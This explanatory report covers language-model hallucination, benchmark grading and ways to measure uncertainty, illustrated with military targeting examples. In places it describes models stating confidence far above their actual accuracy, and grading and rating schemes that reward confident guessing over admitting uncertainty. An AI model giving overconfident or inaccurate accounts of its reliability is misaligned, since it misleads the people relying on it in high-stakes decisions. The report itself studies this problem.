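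The theorem also explains why language models rarely misspell words. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to separate correct from incorrect spellings, which brings the lower bound on its errors close to zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this with sorting pet photographs. A classifier can learn to distinguish cats from dogs, but it cannot learn to determine a pet's birthday from a photograph.

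### Facts that appear once in training

A second theorem applies this result to facts without a pattern, which Kalai's team call arbitrary facts. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

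Singletons matter because they indicate how many facts the training data lack, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 training examples each contain a fact that appears in no other example, an example removed at random has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fact that the other 999 lack. A new example from the same source is almost equivalent to the removed one, so about 20 per cent of new examples should contain facts that were absent from training. The theorem predicts errors on these unseen facts, not on the 200 singletons, which the model may have memorised.

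With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The correction terms lower that figure, by an amount that depends on N. For birthdays, |E| is 364, which gives the following values if δ is zero.

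| Training examples (N) | Singleton rate | 2/364 | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.3% |

With fewer than about 300,000 examples, the corrections exceed 20 per cent and the bound is useless. If δ were 5 percentage points, every figure in the last column would fall by that amount. With 100 million examples, a calibrated model can provably keep its error rate to at most 20.1 per cent, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

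Simulations in Miao and Kearns (2025), *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, support the theorem. Hallucinations rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training text. Deliberately making a model less calibrated reduced hallucinations, which fits the formula because a larger δ lowers the bound. In some runs, giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6 per cent of the training text, halved the hallucination rate.

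The term 2/|E| limits the theorem's use in targeting because it grows as the number of possible wrong answers, |E|, falls. It is negligible for questions about grid references, names and times, which have thousands of possible answers. But if the question is whether a vehicle is a tank, a truck or a tractor, there are only two wrong answers, so the term equals 1 and the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

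Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the theorem in 2024, and *Innovation* (2026) describes another limit in that version. When the training text is large compared with the number of unseen facts, the theorem's guarantee holds only if none of those facts is much more probable than the rest.

### Causes other than rare facts

Language models are known for inventing academic references. Yet the title of a real publication usually appears in many places, including the author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate for titles (the share that appear only once in the training data) should be low. Kalai's team accept that their theorem does not explain these errors, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

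A model can also be badly suited to a task. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. Language models process text as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly.

Training text also contains errors, and models reproduce them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, since models can repeat common misconceptions. Such an answer may be very stable. If many web pages wrongly describe a factory as a weapons plant, a model may repeat that description every time an analyst asks.

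### Why hallucinations survive later training

Post-training reduces hallucinations but does not remove them. Kalai's team attribute some of those that remain to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model that guesses will score at least as well as one that abstains, however unlikely its guesses are to be right.

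Of the ten popular benchmarks the team reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth used a scale, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI published results for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

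A leaderboard that ranks models only by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model declined to answer more often, but slightly more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this kind of grading discourages a remedy. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 per cent for Grok 4. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy scores would have a reason to reject the procedure.

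The experiment does not show that any developer has rejected such a remedy for this reason. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The theory attributes much of the problem to benchmarks, but developers choose which scores to pursue.

Human ratings, like grading, can push models towards confident answers. Developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. After pretraining, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was weaker after reinforcement learning, further training that rewards preferred answers.

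### Confidence targets

Kalai's team propose to put the grading rule in the prompt. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A model's expected score for answering is above zero only when its confidence, p, is greater than the target, t, so it does better to abstain when its confidence is below the target. Suppose a model that identifies a building as a command post has an 85 per cent chance of being right.

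| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 85% | Wrong answers per 1,000, if all are exactly at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.70 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.50 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −14.00 | 10 |

With a target of 0.5, the model should identify the building as a command post. This rule gives equal weight to the harm of a false identification and the benefit of a correct one. It might suit an analyst who wants a list of places to photograph again, where a mistake wastes a little drone time. It would be reckless for nominating buildings to attack, since almost half of the nominations could be wrong.

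With a target of 0.9, the model should abstain on this building. Identifications that meet the target could justify further checks with another sensor, but up to one in ten could still be false. A target of 0.99 gives one false identification the same weight as 99 correct ones. American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first day of the war in Iran, and even with a target of 0.99, that many nominations could include ten false ones. The model would also abstain much more often, so analysts would have to identify more objects themselves.

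These targets work only if the model's confidence is calibrated. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers added the grading rule to each question, and the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the comparison procedure. They would have scored higher by never answering. An instruction to answer only when 90 per cent sure therefore does not ensure that 90 per cent of the answers are right.

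With a single penalty, a model is also penalized as much for mistaking an empty warehouse for a command post as for mistaking a hospital for one. The researchers consider it impractical for general benchmarks to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the task and the user. An armed force testing a model for one task could set different penalties for different mistakes, but it would have to decide how much worse one mistake is than another.

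### When an analyst supplies the documents

The theorem on singletons concerns facts that a model must recall from training. A question such as "Where is the battery tonight?" is harder for a model working alone, because no training text could contain the answer. But the battery's position is not arbitrary. It depends on roads, terrain and the enemy's habits, so a model might guess a likely area more often than by chance.

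Retrieval may put the answer in the prompt. If last night's drone report gives the battery's grid reference, the model only has to copy it, and it doesn't matter how often the fact appeared in training. The user can also open the cited report to check the answer. Kalai's team acknowledge that several studies found fewer hallucinations with retrieval.

If a search misses the relevant report, the model has to abstain or guess, and grading answers only as right or wrong has favoured guessing. Kalai et al. make this point and add that search may not prevent miscalculations or other contradictions of the supplied material.

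*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the company Vectara, reports that even when a search finds relevant documents, models add unsupported information or contradict the documents. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, and "faithfulness" means agreement with the documents.) Vectara has tracked this since 2023 by having models summarise articles and using another model to check the summaries. It later added a checker that draws on examples labelled by people, because existing automatic checkers had limitations.

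In the compound example, the report mentions two trucks and a guard at the gate. A model might write that "two military trucks delivered supplies to a guarded compound". The words "military" and "delivered supplies" are not in the report, but they fit the kind of text in which guarded compounds usually appear. Some unsupported additions, such as the name of the province, are usually harmless, but these make the compound look more like a military objective.

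If the analyst saves the summary to the same database, a later search may retrieve it as though it were a separate report. A second summary could then cite two sources for military trucks, even though the only original source was a drone report that did not call the trucks military.

Errors can also persist within a conversation. *HalluHard*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, remained hard for leading models even when they could search the web. On tasks that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns, and between 3 and 20 per cent of incorrect references reappeared. This happens because the prompt for each new answer includes the earlier ones. On coding tasks, hallucinations became less common as the conversation went on and the questions became narrower.

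Investigating medical incidents is closer to an analyst's work than answering trivia questions. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four models on finding the causes of safety incidents in radiotherapy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fabricated or inaccurate information in 11 per cent of cases, Grok 3 in 29 per cent, GPT-4o in 32 per cent and OpenAI's o3 in 61 per cent. These models are now old, and "inaccurate" may include faulty inferences as well as inventions. Experts still rated all four models satisfactory on qualities such as relevance and logical reasoning, so a report can be useful overall and still contain a false detail.

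Some wrong answers result from ambiguous questions. If an analyst asks about "the northern depot" and there are two, a model may describe the wrong one without saying anything false about it. Kalai's team exclude such cases from their theory because nobody can judge the answer without knowing what the user meant.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai's team argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, in reply to researchers who have argued that language models will always hallucinate. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which need never hallucinate because it answers only the questions it can look up or compute and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI says more generally that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain.

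The counterexample disproves the strongest claim, but it relies on a fixed list of answers, and a system useful to an analyst has to handle questions nobody anticipated, such as what connects three reports from different sensors. Other theoretical work that Kalai's team cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

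To abstain, a model also needs a way to tell which of its answers are doubtful. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence each time. One way to estimate confidence is to compare repeated answers to the same question, but a model with a confident misconception may give the same wrong answer each time.

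The software around the model can also leave it no way to abstain. This happens, for example, if a target file has a required field for a building's function and the only options are "command post", "weapons store" and "barracks". Adding "not established" to the list would take little effort, as long as planners do not treat every file with that entry as unfinished work for the model to complete.

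### Hallucination and abstention rates in 2026

The 2026 experiment tested Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which belong to the two model families that public accounts connect with Maven. With no grading rule in the prompt, Grok 4 answered 49 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Its score with a penalty of 1 per error was 0.02, which implies that it answered about 47 per cent wrongly and abstained on about 4 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 37 per cent right, 30 per cent wrong and 33 per cent unanswered.

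Newer models do better on a broader benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining, and final scores range from −100 to 100. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

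By late 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had raised the best score to 54 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The improvement is probably larger than the rise in score, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

The 4 per cent is a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It is not the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero, while a model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and the other wrongly would have a rate of 100 per cent.

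Two leading models show the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon has a published net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a published net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68 per cent, the highest on the benchmark. If partial answers earn no points, Gemini's accuracy and Claude's hallucination rate can be estimated from these figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Wrong among full answers |
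|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Fable gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable scores 68 and Carbon scores 59. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Fable would score about −130 and Carbon between 15 and 20. With a penalty of 99, both would score lower than a model that never answered. Both models might abstain more often if the prompt stated these penalties, as the four models in the 2026 experiment did.

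The benchmark tests recall of professional and academic facts, so its percentages do not estimate how often a model would add unsupported details to a drone report. They also cannot be compared with the radiotherapy figures, which count cases containing a false detail. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* concludes that no widely accepted measure captures every kind of hallucination. An armed force that wants a rate for target files would have to check a sample of its own summaries against the source reports, and count abstentions and unsupported details separately.

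## Ways to measure whether a language model is unsure

A system needs a measure of uncertainty to decide when to abstain from answering. Suppose an analyst asks a language model what a building in a satellite image is used for, and the model outputs "warehouse". Researchers have four main ways to estimate how uncertain that answer is. They can check the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens, ask the model to state its confidence, compare repeated answers to the same question, or apply conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate.

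Researchers usually evaluate such measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a measure can rank answers well even if the answers it rates at 90 per cent are right only 60 per cent of the time.

### Token probabilities

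This method needs no extra questions, but it needs the token probabilities, which commercial developers do not always provide. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had no access to them for GPT-4 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers score lower than short ones. If each token has a probability of 90 per cent, a ten-token answer scores 35 per cent and a twenty-token answer scores 12 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this effect, and both answers would score 90 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

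A harder problem is that a model can split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. It might give "warehouse" a probability of 40 per cent, "storage building" 35 per cent and "depot" 20 per cent. Each probability is low, but the three answers mean nearly the same thing and together have a probability of 95 per cent.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) explains that token probabilities measure confidence in generating a text, so a fluent false answer can have as high a probability as a true one. "I don't know" can have an equally high probability if developers have trained the model to output it for unanswerable questions. When the questions asked for citations, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be false.

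A variant, P(True), uses a new prompt that contains the answer and asks whether it is true or false. The measure is the probability the model gives to the token for "true", so this method also requires access to token probabilities.

### Asking the model for its confidence

An analyst can also add "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" to the question. This method can be used with any model because it needs only the model's text output. But the model generates the number in the same way as the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often their own answers are right.

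*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with an analysis registered in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while their accuracy averaged 79 per cent. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

One test varied the difficulty of a single type of question. Each model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supplied the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated an average probability of 34.2 per cent, but the true figure was 9.6 per cent.

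| Model | Average stated confidence | Average true probability | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 |

All three models guessed about equally well. Haiku's stated confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder, while Gemini's fell almost as fast as its chance of success. The five models their developers market as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

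ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of these were unanswerable without local knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

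where pᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer costs 0.90 at a stated confidence of 95 per cent, but only 0.30 at 55 per cent. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25 per cent each time will score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models at the time.

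A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105. This score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and the volunteer answered only 70.5 per cent of the questions correctly, against 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.21 and Gemini 0.14. The volunteer therefore gained more from varying their confidence between questions, which suggests a better sense of which answers were doubtful. However, the comparison rests on one volunteer, and the benchmark predates Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.1.

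Other results are less favourable to the models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either did not predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence also differed widely between models, so a confidence score was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right.

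Small models, which an armed force might run on its own equipment, can be worse still. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time. A rule that blocked every answer below that level would block fewer than 10 per cent of their answers.

A model's internal activity may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads this estimate and steers the stated confidence towards it. The method substantially lowered the calibration error of every model in the study, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial developers usually lack.

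### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature above zero, and see how much the answers differ. Researchers who run wargames with language models have scored inconsistency this way. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy, which measures differences in meaning rather than wording.

The software samples several answers, ten in most of the experiments, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other in the context of the question. A language model makes these judgements, and the researchers chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters. The software compares each answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

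Next, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c | x), the probability of that meaning given the prompt x, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x)

with the sum over all groups. The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. When token probabilities are unavailable, the software can use each group's share of the answers instead, and this version performed about as well.

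Suppose the model answers the question about the building ten times.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Barracks | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| School | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The last column adds up to about 0.80 nats. The total can range from 0, if all ten answers have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten meanings differ. If the model had worded each of these ten answers differently, an entropy computed from exact wordings would also be about 2.30.

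The result depends on how the answers are grouped. "Military warehouse" entails "warehouse", but not the reverse, so the two belong in different groups. If three of the seven warehouse answers included the word "military", the entropy would rise to 1.28. An analyst would want that distinction, but similar distinctions are irrelevant in other cases. For a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the question as doubtful.

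Entropy also does not depend on what the alternatives are. Seven warehouses, two barracks and one garage would also give 0.80, although a possible school matters far more to someone planning a strike. An analyst would therefore learn more from seeing the groups than from the entropy alone. Ten samples can also miss an alternative. If the model gives "school" a probability of 10 per cent, about 35 per cent of sets of ten will not include it.

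Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy based on token probabilities without grouping. The models were early ones, such as LLaMA 2. The researchers withheld the background passages that came with some questions because models given those passages made too few errors to study. The figures therefore apply more to recall from training than to questions about documents that an analyst supplies.

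Measuring uncertainty in longer texts takes more steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the software split each text into separate claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. A target file with 40 claims would need at least 120 extra answers.

### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Suppose the building is a school and all ten answers are "barracks". The answers form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. It would also be 0 if all ten answers were "school", because agreement between samples measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct.

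When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which would give an entropy of 1.10 nats. But in ten trials it counted either 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Answers that fall into two groups cannot have an entropy above 0.69 nats, so this question would look safer than the one about the warehouse, even though all ten answers were wrong.

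Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 further samples for each wrong answer and counted the error as self-consistent if all the samples had the same meaning as the original answer. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | AUROC when wrong answers varied | AUROC when wrong answers were self-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
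| Token probabilities | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

Semantic entropy did much worse partly by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the repeated answers agreed. Token probabilities and P(True) had no such built-in disadvantage, but they also did much worse. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors as small models, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

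These errors limit how safe a system can become by abstaining. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are false. A system that gives only those 400 answers will still be wrong 15 per cent of the time, and no stricter entropy threshold is possible. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found a similar lower limit on the error rate when a small model answered biomedical questions. They set the threshold to reach a low target error rate, but the actual rate stayed well above the target.

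A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. Adding one brought the error rate closer to the target. But a probe needs labelled examples, and Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier performed worse when the questions differed from its training examples.

A second model can also help detect errors that the first makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model process the first one's answers and training a probe on the internal states of both.

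These tests used trivia and science questions, which the models answered from memory. In targeting, both models may receive the same documents. Suppose the prompt includes a month-old report that lists the school as a barracks because soldiers slept there for a week. All ten samples will probably repeat "barracks", and a second model given the same report is likely to produce the same answer. More samples from that prompt add no evidence about the building, but a new photograph might.

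### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs a list of possible labels, a score for how badly each label fits, and calibration cases for which people have confirmed the correct label. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the label.

Suppose an armed force has confirmed the use of 99 buildings and wants sets of labels that include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time. The software computes the misfit score of the correct label for each building and takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the software returns every label with a misfit score of 0.85 or less, so it includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15 per cent. If the model gives a new building 70 per cent for "warehouse", 20 for "barracks" and 10 for "school", the set is "warehouse or barracks".

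With n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

If the new building is comparable to the 99 others, the misfit score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will typically produce larger sets.

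The guarantee applies to the average over all buildings. Suppose half the sets list every possible label, and so cannot be wrong, while the other half list a single label that is wrong one time in five. The overall error rate is 10 per cent, which meets the target, but planners who act only on single-label sets will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the buildings are schools, the sets could omit "school" every time it is the correct label and still meet the target.

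### Why the guarantee may fail in war

The argument from ranks requires exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as every ordering of the cases being equally likely. Drawing all 100 buildings at random from one population would satisfy this condition.

An armed force can break this condition by changing its own software. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on exam-style questions, aiming for sets of answers that included the correct one 90 per cent of the time. The sets included it 90.2 per cent of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, but an average of 63.9 per cent when only the temperature or the numerical precision differed.

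In the earlier example of a vehicle under the trees, the model gives "launcher" 24 per cent at a temperature of 1, so a cut-off of 15 per cent keeps it in the set. At 0.5, "launcher" falls to 12 per cent and drops out, although the vehicle and the model are the same. Developers can calibrate separately for each setting and use the most cautious threshold, but this protects only at the settings they tried, and it makes the sets larger.

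An enemy can break exchangeability on purpose. Suppose the calibration data show buildings in peacetime, when barracks had fences and rows of parked trucks. The enemy then moves its soldiers into ordinary houses and hides the trucks. The model may give "barracks" less than 15 per cent for most of the buildings that soldiers occupy, so the correct label is missing from far more than 10 per cent of the sets. If the armed force recalibrates on these houses and attacks some of them, the enemy may move again.

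Researchers have worked on weaker versions of this problem. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which improved results on a standard benchmark of exam questions. This can help only if some calibration cases are similar enough. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, altered the calibration inputs to imitate an attack, which kept the error rate near its target over a range of attack strengths. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how far the guarantee can degrade if the change to the input stays within a fixed bound, but an enemy who moves a battalion or plants a false report could exceed that bound.

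### How readers understand uncertainty

A screen that shows "warehouse, 70 per cent" might be displaying a token probability, the model's stated confidence or seven matching answers out of ten. An officer may read any of these as the chance that the building is a warehouse. A conformal set's 90 per cent is also easy to misread, because it describes how often the procedure succeeds across many buildings, and may be far too high for the one on the screen.

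Readers have to decide for themselves what probability a word such as "probably" stands for, and they may differ in how much doubt they notice. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model answers on a five-point scale for six qualities, including how uncertain and how plausible they seemed. Some scenarios were close to military work, such as deciding whether an approaching object was a ship.

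The raters' overall agreement on uncertainty was 0.04, the lowest for any of the six qualities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of raters who had judged at least five of the same answers agreed much more, averaging 0.60 on a similar scale. The researchers advise against treating the agreement figures as absolute because few raters judged the same answers. The raters also judged whole answers, so their ratings do not show whether "probably" or "70 per cent" would serve an officer better.

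The raters found the answers fairly plausible on average but gave them only 2.43 out of 5 for making their sources and assumptions clear. A reader can therefore find an answer convincing without seeing what supports it.

Research that Nias and colleagues cite suggests that people make better decisions when uncertainty is shown in a form they can interpret. For the building, the display could give a test record such as "when seven of ten answers agreed, the system was correct for 124 of 200 confirmed buildings". It could also show that two answers were "barracks" and one was "school", so that the officer knows which possibilities to check.

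## How the wording of a prompt changes the answer

Two analysts who want to know the same thing rarely word the question the same way. They should get the same answer, but a language model sometimes gives them different ones. Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's answer caused by changes in wording or format that do not alter the question's meaning. Format includes details a reader would hardly notice, such as capitalization or whether a list of options uses letters or numbers.

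### Four reasons why an answer changes

Rewording is only one possible cause of a changed answer.

| What differs | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | "What is the building at the crossroads used for?" and "What function does the building at the crossroads serve?" | No |
| Emphasis or framing | "Rank these sites by threat and by strength of evidence" and "Rank these sites mainly by threat" | Possibly |
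| Random choice of tokens | The same prompt twice at a temperature above zero | No |
| Rounding in the computer | The same prompt twice at temperature zero | No |

Framing is the hardest of these to judge. The questions "What in this report suggests that the building is a command post?" and "What in this report suggests that it is not?" call for different facts, so a model can give a different list for each without contradicting itself. But if it identifies the building from the same report as a command post in one answer and a school in the other, the framing has determined the identification.

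Random variation in a model's answers can look like prompt sensitivity. If one wording gives "warehouse" in seven runs out of ten and another gives it in six, chance could easily explain the difference. Researchers therefore repeat each prompt many times or set the temperature to zero, though even then the same prompt can give different answers.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

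A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why rounding in these sums is only part of the reason the same prompt can produce different answers. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up the sums differently when the batch size changes. The same request in the same batch can give the same result every time, but the user does not control the batch, so an analyst's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

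The rounding differences are tiny. At temperature zero they matter only when the top two tokens are almost tied, but one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding can also change the output at higher temperatures. It has less effect on short answers and on models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Developers can measure this effect by running the same questions on different set-ups, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) did with 12 configurations.

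Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affects the output. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5 per cent. Another project, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. An armed force might do this for target files, so that investigators could later rerun a prompt and get the same output, provided they had the same model version and retrieved documents.

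### Why equivalent prompts lead to different probabilities

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probability of every possible next token. Two wordings of the same question produce different hidden states, h₀ and h₁.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a function that turns such a list into the logarithm of a token's probability. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line. Mathematicians call this approximation a first-order Taylor expansion, and for a token y it gives

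log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in the list changes. The product on the right cannot be larger than the length of g times the distance between the two lists, so

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

to the same approximation. Rewording can have little effect if the gradient is small or if the two wordings produce similar lists.

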